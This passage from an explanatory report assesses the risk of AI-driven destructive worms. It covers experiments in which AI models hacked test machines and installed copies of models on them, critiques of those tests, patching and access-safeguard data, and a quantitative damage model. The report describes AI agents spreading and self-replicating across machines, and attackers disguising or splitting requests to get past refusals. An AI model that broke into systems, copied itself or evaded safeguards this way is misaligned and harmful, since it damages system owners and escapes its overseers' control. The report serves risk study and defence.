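Another uncertainty is who could build such a worm. Guan and colleagues attribute their results largely to the software they wrote around the model, and argue that earlier tests underestimated small models because those tests lacked such software. Their six-member team included specialists in AI security. They have withheld the model's name and important details of the software, and they say they will not release the code. If they are right about the software's importance, a hobbyist who downloads the same model would still have most of the work left to do. An AI-driven worm might then spare its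 author from developing an elite exploit but require building this software, which also takes rare skills. Nobody has tested whether AI coding agents could build it for a less skilled attacker.

### Can the model copy itself too?

A worm that depends on a commercial AI service stops working if the provider cuts it off. To avoid this, an AI-driven worm would have to bring its own model or set one up on the machines it infects.

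In the Toronto team's 15 main runs, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a captured machine with suitable hardware, and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say the shared pool did not raise the overall success rate, but may have made the worm look faster than it would have been without the pool.

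A month earlier Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had published tests in which a model had to break into another computer and start a working copy of an AI model there. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind. The results varied widely:

| Model in charge | Model it copied | Success rate |
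|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters (open-weight) | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters (open-weight) | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The best result has risen very quickly, since Claude Opus 4 managed only about 5% in May 2025, according to The Decoder. But Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights (parameters), so it installed a Qwen model instead of copying itself. The next attack would have depended on Qwen, which succeeded much less often. The open-weight models' success rates of 6–33% are therefore more relevant to a worm that has to keep going without outside help.

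Palisade also built a simulator that projects what would happen if agents spread this well in the real world. With Opus 4.6, it projected 13,000 copies in 12 hours, as Live in the Future reports. The number of copies would double about every 53 minutes, compared with about every 72 minutes for WannaCry infections at first. Palisade presents the projection as a theoretical maximum, not a forecast, and a real outbreak seems unlikely to come close because so few computers can run a large model.

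### Smaller models on cheaper devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman looked at whether a worm could do without powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), they report that a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 cheap Android TV boxes linked together.

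That model produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 1,400 an hour. If attacking one machine took 300 requests with 300-token answers, the 15 boxes would need almost three days for each target. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a worm to take days to double. If each doubling took three days, growing from one device to a million would take two months, compared with about a day at WannaCry's early rate. They worry more that the worm would be hard to remove, because it would have no central point to shut down.

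In another test, researchers told models to spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But it was too big to run on the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

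Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, a small model would have matched GLM-5.2 only on a simplified test.

A model's size matters because large files take time to move and are easier to notice. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer, and the file was 768 megabytes even after compression. At the same rate, the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's test would take up about 20 gigabytes, thousands of times as much as WannaCry. Saxton's model would be far easier to move, but it was not very reliable. Given control of three devices, it reported switching on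 a garage light that did not exist. A worm's author currently has to choose between a model that is easy to copy and one that is good at hacking, although the gap is narrowing.

### What the sceptics say

All three experiments made the worm's task easier than it would be in reality:

| | Toronto | Palisade | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model have to break in? | Yes | Yes | No, the machines required no login |
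| Were the targets vulnerable by design? | Yes, all of them | Yes | Yes, all of them |
| Did anything try to stop it? | No | No | Not reported |
| Did the model in charge run on captured machines? | Only in a separate test | Yes, for the Qwen models | No |

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study in the most detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly told to spread, and that they could enter the target machines without a password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections.

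Kurtzer is right that the test involved no hacking, and since GLM-5.2 never left its server, it did not copy itself either. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this, describing the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Anthropic also competes with the companies that release open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about such models.

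The objection that the programs had orders to spread matters if the worry is that an AI model might escape on its own initiative, but it has little bearing on destructive worms, because a person who released one would give it those orders. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts it spoke to about Palisade's tests worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques.

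Palisade's work did not alarm some specialists. Michał Woźniak, an independent cybersecurity expert, said he would not lose sleep over it, according to The Slop, a news site written by AI. A real attacker's agent would have to find vulnerable machines, work out which of them could run a large model, and get past security software that Palisade had not installed.

The Toronto team says in reply to such doubts that the experiment was meant to test only whether a model could adapt its attacks to different machines. It made sense to leave out antivirus software and firewalls for that. The researchers also chose not to make the worm hide, and they warn that a real attacker would not hold back like this. Both points are fair, but because of these choices nobody knows how the worm would do against ordinary defences, whether or not it tried to hide.

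David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He did not take part in the study, but he commented on the manuscript, according to the paper.

None of the experiments measured destruction. This is only slightly reassuring, because the Toronto worm took full control of most machines, and an attacker with that much control can usually delete whatever is on them. Unlike WannaCry, though, a worm that runs its model on its victims' computers needs their computing power to spread, and it loses some of that power each time it wipes a computer.

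### Has anyone seen one outside a laboratory?

Nobody has publicly reported an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues say their prototype has never run outside its isolated network.

The closest known case is a botnet of Windows computers described in September in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026). It uses xAI's model Grok to choose from a list of preset actions. The model does not invent attacks, and Arghire does not describe the malware as spreading by itself. The botnet depends on a commercial service, so xAI could cut off its access.

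The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the future, because models good enough to attempt this have existed for only a short time. The Toronto worm ran on a model from 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September 2026 anyone could download a model that builds complete exploits by itself. That model, GLM-5.3, is probably much too large to run on most of the machines a worm would reach, but an attacker could run it on rented computers and direct the attack from there. Those computers would give defenders something to shut down, which the Toronto design was meant to avoid.

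## Can defenders and limits on access offset the danger?

An AI model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. If the company fixes the flaw first and its users install the patch, a worm can no longer use it. So the effect of AI on worms depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find and get the patches installed, and partly on how long attackers have to wait for models as good as those defenders have.

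### From discovery to an installed patch

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they can secure their software. Within about a month, several of them told the company that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the slow part of this work used to be finding flaws, but now it is checking, reporting and patching them.

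In Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, far fewer flaws had been patched than reported. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high-severity or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587. Anthropic had told maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software, about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. It was still early, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

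Serious flaws found in this scan took two weeks to patch on average. AI can draft a patch much faster, but somebody has to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can add new flaws.

Then users have to install the patch. Halstead and Righetti collected what data they could find on how long this takes:

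| Software | Share patched | Time after the patch's release |
|---|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–14 | 50% | 15 to 268 days, depending on the program |
| Various programs, 2008–14 | 90% | 129 to 799 days, depending on the program |
| Windows 10, 2020 | 90% | One week |
| Windows, 2021 | 80–90% | One month |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | 80% | 10 days |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Over 92% | 23 days |

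The patching figures for Exchange are probably better than usual, because attackers were already using the flaws and this was widely known. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months, though they found no good recent data.

If a program runs on a billion computers and 90% of them are patched, 100 million are still unpatched, which is more than the 73 million that a worm encrypts in the worst Lloyd's scenario. Many of the unpatched computers would be behind firewalls where a worm could not easily reach them. But the last 10% tend to stay unpatched for a long time, and some old devices never get a patch because their makers have stopped issuing updates.

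AI helps much less with installing updates than with the other steps. Organisations test updates first, and they may have to take important systems offline to install them. AI has also made this delay more dangerous. Developers and researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to update. Keeping the details private helps less if a model can quickly work out the flaw from the patch, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

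### What has Project Glasswing fixed?

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. According to The Hacker News, by October the company had claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

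These figures all count flaws found, and the number fixed is much harder to establish. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

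Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the 217 as the result of the whole project, which can't be right because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger appears to cover Anthropic's scan of open-source software and to leave out what the partners fix in their own products.

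The ledger also seems to miss some open-source fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. Garrity wrote both VulnCheck analyses and works for the company, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The total number of fixes could be from several hundred to tens of thousands. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release the details.

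Claude also rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by November and confirmed six, all as low-severity. Curl is unusually well checked, so its results are probably worse than most projects would see, but every false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch.

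Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck has traced to Anthropic, or about one in 221. VulnCheck argues from this that the danger is overstated, but Google's figures imply a lower rate, about one in 431, for all flaws published in 2026. Two cases are too few to show that the flaws traced to Anthropic are more attractive to attackers than average, and the two rates come from different sources. Still, they give no reason to think that these flaws are less useful to attackers.

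These totals are a poor measure of protection against worms, because a worm's author cares most about the few flaws that could support an elite exploit. Fixing ten of those flaws would do more good than fixing 10,000 others, but nobody has published how many of the ones that matter most Project Glasswing has found or fixed.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Installing patches faster is the obvious response, and Anthropic has asked organisations to spend less time testing them first, but events in November 2026 showed the drawback of this approach.

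AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and an alert in October led to urgent calls to update. On 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to "come back up" after the PHP patching. The agency attributed the outage to routine maintenance (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

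Several other large outages happened within a week of that one, and it is tempting to blame them all on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks had also made the connection. The public evidence for it is weaker in the other cases:

- Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. It said AI was not the cause, but did not say what the fix was for.
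- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.
- Apple blamed an internal update.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. A senior official blamed one outage on patches for flaws that AI had found, but we don't know whether such patches caused the several others.

Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that pressure to patch quickly can increase downtime. An organisation that suffers a bad update may also test the next one for longer, which would leave it exposed in the meantime. But a destructive worm destroys data, which a failed update usually leaves intact. Patching quickly is probably worth some outages if a worm could use the flaw, but probably not for most other flaws, so it becomes more important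 to identify the ones a worm could use.

### Who gains, and when?

Halstead and Righetti expect new AI abilities to increase the risk from worms for an initial period of two weeks to three months. AI helps both sides find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches. But it does little to get patches installed, so attackers can use more flaws before users update.

Halstead and Righetti are unsure about the longer run. They think defenders could start to benefit after six to 12 months, as newer software replaces old. Developers can use AI to remove flaws before releasing software, an advantage that attackers can't match. Major attacks also push people to improve their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did. But models may keep finding flaws in software already in use, and people may write much more software.

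The benefit could plausibly start in six to 12 months, but the full benefit could take far longer. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, which was more than seven years old at the time. A worm can spread widely among machines whose owners never moved to the safer version.

Defenders' success also depends heavily on whether they find the same flaws as attackers. If they do, each patch removes a flaw attackers could use, but otherwise defenders can fix thousands of flaws without fixing the ones attackers have found. Halstead and Righetti see arguments both ways, since automation could make searches more alike, but people use different models and give them different instructions.

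Anthropic's ledger offers a little evidence that separate searches turn up many of the same flaws, which may be good news for defenders. Its count of duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, nearly a quarter of the findings Anthropic had made public. VulnCheck presents this as a failing, because other people often find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. The jump is so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records.

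Exploit writing can help defenders as well as attackers. A defender with 10,000 possible flaws needs to know which ones matter, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. Halstead and Righetti class exploit writing as a gain for attackers alone, which is a little too simple.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that there is a single answer. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. But they also have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running, while attackers can choose when and whom to strike. Lohn also collected 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each argument and claim. He describes 44 likely effects,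 some helping attackers and others helping defenders, and calls his assessments preliminary.

Some of these advantages apply differently to worms than to targeted spying. A worm's author needs one flaw that a great many machines share, so a single vendor can protect most of them with one patch, while a spy can use any flaw the target organisation happens to have. However, the spy must also get past that organisation's defences, while the worm's author can still hit everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

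Much like Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic expects a risky period while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by much safer software. The evidence from 2026 fits the first half of that prediction quite well, but it is too early to test the second half.

### How companies limit access

AI companies can also try to keep the strongest abilities away from attackers. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate systems that detect and block such requests. They monitor use and ban accounts. They can release a model in stages, or remove some safeguards only for people whose identity and work they have checked.

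Anthropic uses all of these. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme for vetted users, Anthropic blocks everyone from activities that have almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks some activities that are part of normal security work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but vetted users can unlock these.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, and may need to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Red Team Access, which includes exploit development, is for organisations that can show they test systems with permission. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for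 misuse.

The Hacker News reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did at each level on 50 hacking tasks:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The safeguards clearly work against someone who simply asks for help, but the results don't show how well they would work against someone who spends weeks disguising requests or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. The results also show that a Red Team account is as useful as access without safeguards, so protection then depends on vetting users and preventing account theft. Anthropic therefore requires background checks and strong login security at that level.

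Every access level prohibits the mass destruction of data, but this is probably the rule that matters least for destructive worms, because payloads are already cheap to buy. Exploits are scarcer, and legitimate testers want help with them.

Monitoring may be more useful against someone writing a worm than against an ordinary thief. If an exploit takes three months to develop, the AI company has three months to notice. But the attacker's work may look just like a security researcher's until the worm is released.

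In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. In June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking. Access stopped for all users later that month after a US export-control directive, but a newer version of Fable is now generally available. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to judge how much the safeguards improved between its May statement and Fable's release.

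OpenAI similarly restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the website AppSec Santa (2026). But restricting a specialist model achieves less as ordinary models improve. For example, XBOW built its Chrome exploit with an OpenAI model that anyone could use.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised in their published safety frameworks to reduce catastrophic cyber risks from their models. These frameworks set out how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Laws in California and New York now require leading AI companies to publish such a framework and follow it. Halstead and Righetti think companies lack good accounts of how the abilities shown by a given test result would lead to harm, which makes it hard to set thresholds. They recommend testing specifically for the ability to develop elite exploits.

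### Safeguards or a head start?

In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked how two policies would change the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage if AI had reached Elite Exploit Uplift. Respondents compared each policy with releasing the model's weights with no safeguards.

Under the first policy, the model stays closed and refuses to find flaws or write exploits for anyone. Under the second, the public version has the same safeguards for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters use an unrestricted version. After that, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

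The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. Participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which policy would work best.

Respondents thought closed models would mainly hold back hobbyists and individual professionals (TA1 and TA2). More skilled attackers could get around the safeguards, or steal the weights and sell exploits as a service. The closed-model policy assumes security that would stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker but not a leading state. A model that refuses everyone would also be no use to defenders.

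Many respondents doubted that the four-month head start was long enough to fix so many flaws. Some argued that the open release at the end would cancel most of the benefit. If defenders use the time well, more of the benefit would last than this suggests, because flaws that users have already patched stay patched. But the release would still help attackers find flaws that defenders had missed.

In 2026, Anthropic combined safeguards for the public with unrestricted access for far more defenders than the survey considered, and it has not released the model's weights. This approach differs from both policies and seems better than either on its own, as long as attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

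### How long can a limit hold?

A company's limits on access apply only to its own models, so they lose most of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things.

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build complete exploits by itself, was available about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it may well be worse at the task. The forecast by Cheng and colleagues implies a gap of seven to 13 months before open-weight models match Mythos Preview.

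Even a five-month lead could be long enough to protect most machines from a flaw that a defender finds on the first day and reports at once. If the patch takes two weeks to write, and 90% of users take between two weeks and three months to install it, most machines would be safe from that flaw after one to three and a half months.

However, most flaws sit in a backlog before Anthropic makes them public. In early November the backlog held more than 30,000 findings. At the rate of the previous two months, publishing them all would take about a year, even if the model found nothing new. Many are minor or will turn out to be duplicates, and Anthropic could deal with the worst ones first. But a lead of five months, or even 13, is not much time for a backlog that large.

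Defenders' lead in AI models also gives less protection once a patch is out, because attackers may be able to work out the flaw from the patch with even an older model. Protection then depends more on how quickly people install the patch than on how far ahead the defenders' model is.

Even a long head start for defenders won't protect a machine that nobody updates, so Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and extra login checks. Against a destructive worm, the most valuable measure may be a backup that the worm cannot reach. The backup can turn a permanent loss of data into days or weeks of disruption, though it won't keep the worm out.

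## How much does AI add to the expected damage?

For a destructive worm to cause damage, someone must be able to build it and willing to release it, and the amount of damage depends on how far it spreads. Halstead and Righetti combine estimates of these three factors to calculate how much AI adds to the expected damage. They estimate that if AI reached Elite Exploit Uplift, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

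Expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. If a worm that would cause $10 billion in damage has a 20% chance of appearing this year, the expected damage for the year is $2 billion, even though the actual damage will be either nothing or $10 billion.

### How the model works

For each of the five levels of attacker, the model first multiplies capability by willingness to get p, the chance of an attack from that level in a given year. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker at that level could build a destructive worm, including the exploit, within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a worm if able to.

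The chance of an attack from any of the five levels is then:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one level does not attack, so their product is the chance that nobody attacks. Adding the five chances instead would count a year with two attacks twice.

Multiplying the result by the damage per attack gives the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti calculate this twice, first assuming no further improvement in AI and then assuming Elite Exploit Uplift, and the difference between the two is the marginal risk.

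The model covers only the first major worm of the year. The pair did not try to predict whether that worm would lead people to improve their security or inspire copycats. They also used few inputs, because simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse.

### A worked example

This table applies the formula to Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, with no further improvement in AI.

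| Level | Can build the whole worm, including the exploit | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyist | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| TA2, individual professional | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3, experienced group | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4, lesser cyber state | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| TA5, leading cyber state | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

The combined chance is 4.2% a year, or about one attack every 24 years. Two-thirds of it comes from leading cyber states, so the baseline depends heavily on the 3% estimate of their willingness.

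That estimate is based on very little evidence. In 26 years, one leading state has released a major destructive worm, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year. Halstead and Righetti also multiplied the yearly chance of a war between leading states (0.4% to 4%) by the chance that one of them would then use a worm (20% to 50%). That gives 0.1% to 2% a year.

Suppose that AI enables 25% of TA2 attackers to develop an elite exploit. The figures that follow are an illustration, not the pair's calculation.

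If AI helps with nothing else, only 8% of those attackers can do the remaining work. TA2 capability is then 25% × 8%, or 2%, and the chance of an attack from TA2 is 1.7%. If AI also does the remaining work, TA2 capability is 25% and the chance of an attack is 21%.

| Scenario | Chance of an attack in a year | Added by AI, if an attack costs $10 billion | Added by AI, if an attack costs $150 billion |
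|---|---|---|---|
| No further improvement in AI | 4.2% | – | – |
| AI helps TA2 with exploits only | 5.8% | $0.2 billion a year | $2.4 billion a year |
| AI also does the rest of the work for TA2 | 24.6% | $2.0 billion a year | $30.5 billion a year |

AI adds about 12 times as much expected damage in the last row as in the one above it. On these numbers, an AI model that supplied only exploits would make a fairly small difference, even though exploits may be what attackers lack most. To triple the chance of an attack, AI would also have to raise a TA2 attacker's chance of finishing the rest of the worm from 8% to about 41%.

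The example changes only TA2, but a model this good would also help other attackers. If it gave every TA3, TA4 and TA5 attacker an elite exploit, the 5.8% would rise to 9.7%. Most of that increase would come from lesser cyber states such as North Korea.

In the model, the damage per attack is also the same with and without AI, but a worm with fewer mistakes, or one that uses a flaw with no patch, could do more harm. The effects of the three ways AI could make worms more dangerous multiply. If AI doubled the damage per attack from $10 billion to $20 billion, it would add $4.5 billion a year to the expected damage in the last row, instead of $2.0 billion.

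For their published results, Halstead and Righetti replaced the single numbers with ranges, including $1 billion to $150 billion for the damage. They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For each group of forecasters, the top of the 90% interval is between 10 and 100 times the bottom. Changing the shape of the probability distributions typically moved the median by less than 20%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

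### What the survey respondents expected

The survey gives a second estimate that does not depend on the formula. Halstead and Righetti ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each.

Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered again in the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026. The second wave asked only about capability and willingness, so all the estimates of overall risk come from the first.

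Respondents estimated the damage from destructive worms in 2026, first with no further improvement in AI and then with Elite Exploit Uplift. These are the medians:

| | Experts, no improvement | Experts, with uplift | Superforecasters, no improvement | Superforecasters, with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

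(The 12% and 5% are worked back from the reported increases of 3.5 times and 3 times.)

Respondents said that exploits were the main thing TA2 attackers lacked, and that these attackers are numerous and less restrained than states. Some added that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause massive damage by accident, because they target their attacks poorly.

The proportional increases are more credible than the dollar totals. Halstead and Righetti find the totals that assume no improvement in AI implausible, because they are about ten times the historical average. Between 2009 and 2025, two destructive worms each caused at least $1 billion in damage. Together they caused about $11 billion, or less than $1 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to account for the difference, since most of the damage from worms probably comes from the largest outbreaks.

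Extreme outcomes may explain much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. That chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Even $1 trillion is more than six times the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as the upper bound for a worm today. It is very hard to say whether such a chance should be 0.1% or 0.01%, and the choice could change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

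### Do the two methods agree?

Halstead and Righetti say that their own estimates and the survey medians broadly agree on the size of the risk. The agreement looks weaker when one puts each group's median capability and willingness through the formula:

| Chance of an attack in a year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further improvement in AI | 4% | 38% | 26% |
| AI helps TA2 with exploits only | 6% | 38% | 27% |
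| AI also does the rest of the work for TA2 | 25% | 51% | 44% |

This check is rough because medians from separate questions may not match any one person's views, and the simulation handles uncertainty better. Still, the first row differs by a factor of nine.

The record since 2017 fits a yearly chance of 4% better than 26% or 38%. No destructive worm costing $1 billion or more appeared in the eight years from 2018 to 2025. The probability of eight years without one is about 70% if the yearly chance is 4%, 9% if it is 26%, and 2% if it is 38%.

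But 4% may be too low. Halstead and Righetti calculate a historical rate of about 13% a year since 2009, three times what their medians imply. Counting the two 2017 worms as one event, since both followed the same leak, would halve the rate but still leave it above 4%.

How large AI's effect looks depends on the baseline. With the authors' medians, AI that did everything for TA2 would multiply the chance of an attack by almost six. With the experts' medians, the chance would rise by only about a third, because the experts already consider an attack by a state quite likely. AI that supplied only exploits would change nothing under the experts' medians, because the median expert gave TA2 attackers no chance of doing the rest of the work.

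This is hard to reconcile with the experts' direct answer that uplift would make a $10 billion worm 3.5 times as likely. The experts may have assumed that AI would also help groups and states, or that it would do more than write exploits. The two sets of answers also come from different waves, and half of the experts had dropped out by the second.

The groups also disagree about who would attack. Judging by median forecasts that assume no improvement in AI, the experts attribute most of the danger to leading cyber states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to lesser cyber states and experienced groups, in roughly equal parts. If the experts are right, limiting public access to AI models would not reduce most of the existing risk, because those states can already build worms.

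### Where the model could be wrong

**The model treats thousands of people as one attacker.** It multiplies the chance that *at least one* TA2 attacker is willing by the chance that a *randomly chosen* one is capable. This works if either all of them can build a worm or none can. But Elite Exploit Uplift means that only a quarter of them can develop the exploit.

Suppose ten TA2 attackers are willing, AI does the rest of the work, and each attacker independently has a 25% chance of being able to develop the exploit. The chance that at least one can is 94%, but the model would give at most 25%, however many willing attackers there were.

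The 85% estimate of willingness corresponds to an average of about two willing people. With that average, the total chance of an attack in the last scenario of the worked example would be 40% instead of 25%. With many more willing people, an attack would be close to certain.

**The model assumes that every attempt succeeds.** An attacker who is willing and able always releases a worm that does at least $1 billion in damage. A real attacker might lose interest during three months of full-time work or get caught, and the worm might spread poorly. If half of all attempts failed, the expected damage would be half as large. This error raises the estimate and the previous one lowers it, but nobody has good data on the size of either.

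**It treats related abilities as unrelated.** People who can write exploits are probably better than average at the rest of the work. In the extreme case, the 8% of TA2 attackers who can do the rest would all be among the 25% who gain exploits. The chance of an attack when AI helps only with exploits would then be 11% instead of 6%.

Correlation between the five levels matters much less. Even if attacks from different levels tended to happen in the same years, the 24.6% in the last scenario could fall no lower than 21%.

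The estimate assumes that AI doesn't change how willing attackers are to use elite exploits in worms. If AI made these exploits common enough for their price to collapse, attackers would give up less money by using one in a worm instead of selling it, and more of them might be willing to do so.

Halstead and Righetti say their formula assumes AI doesn't help defenders, because they found that effect too hard to model. The effect could be large enough to change the answer. In the worked example, defenders would have to use AI to cut the damage from each attack by 28% to cancel out AI's help with exploits only, or by 83% to cancel out its help with the whole worm.

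AI could even reduce the expected damage from some attackers. Leading cyber states already have a 95% chance of being able to build a worm, so AI can add very little to that chance. If AI also helped defenders reduce the damage from a worm by just 10%, the expected damage from these states would fall.

The survey's weaknesses affect both methods, because Halstead and Righetti moved some of their own estimates towards its results. They recruited experts who were available and easy to reach, and some of those experts had commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can ever score most of the forecasts, because they depend on hypothetical test results.

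AI's rapid progress since the survey affects these estimates less than it affects the respondents' forecasts of *when* AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. The estimates address what would happen if AI had a certain ability, and that question is still meaningful if the ability arrives early. But they use "no further improvement" as the baseline, which is now out of date because AI has improved a great deal.

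### Other estimates of cyber risk from AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks in more detail. It estimates the risk of several scenarios, each with and without AI. It breaks attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

It then links AI's effect on each part of the risk to scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Some estimates come from people and others from language models. A Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one thing depends on others, combines them into an overall estimate. The results include the proportional increase in expected harm and the tactics AI helps with most.

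Linking risk to test scores lets researchers update the estimate whenever a new model takes the tests, whereas nobody has run the hypothetical study in Elite Exploit Uplift. But a good score may not mean that a real attacker could do much more harm. The extra detail also requires many more estimates, each of which could be wrong. Language models can supply those estimates cheaply, but models trained on similar material may share the same mistakes.

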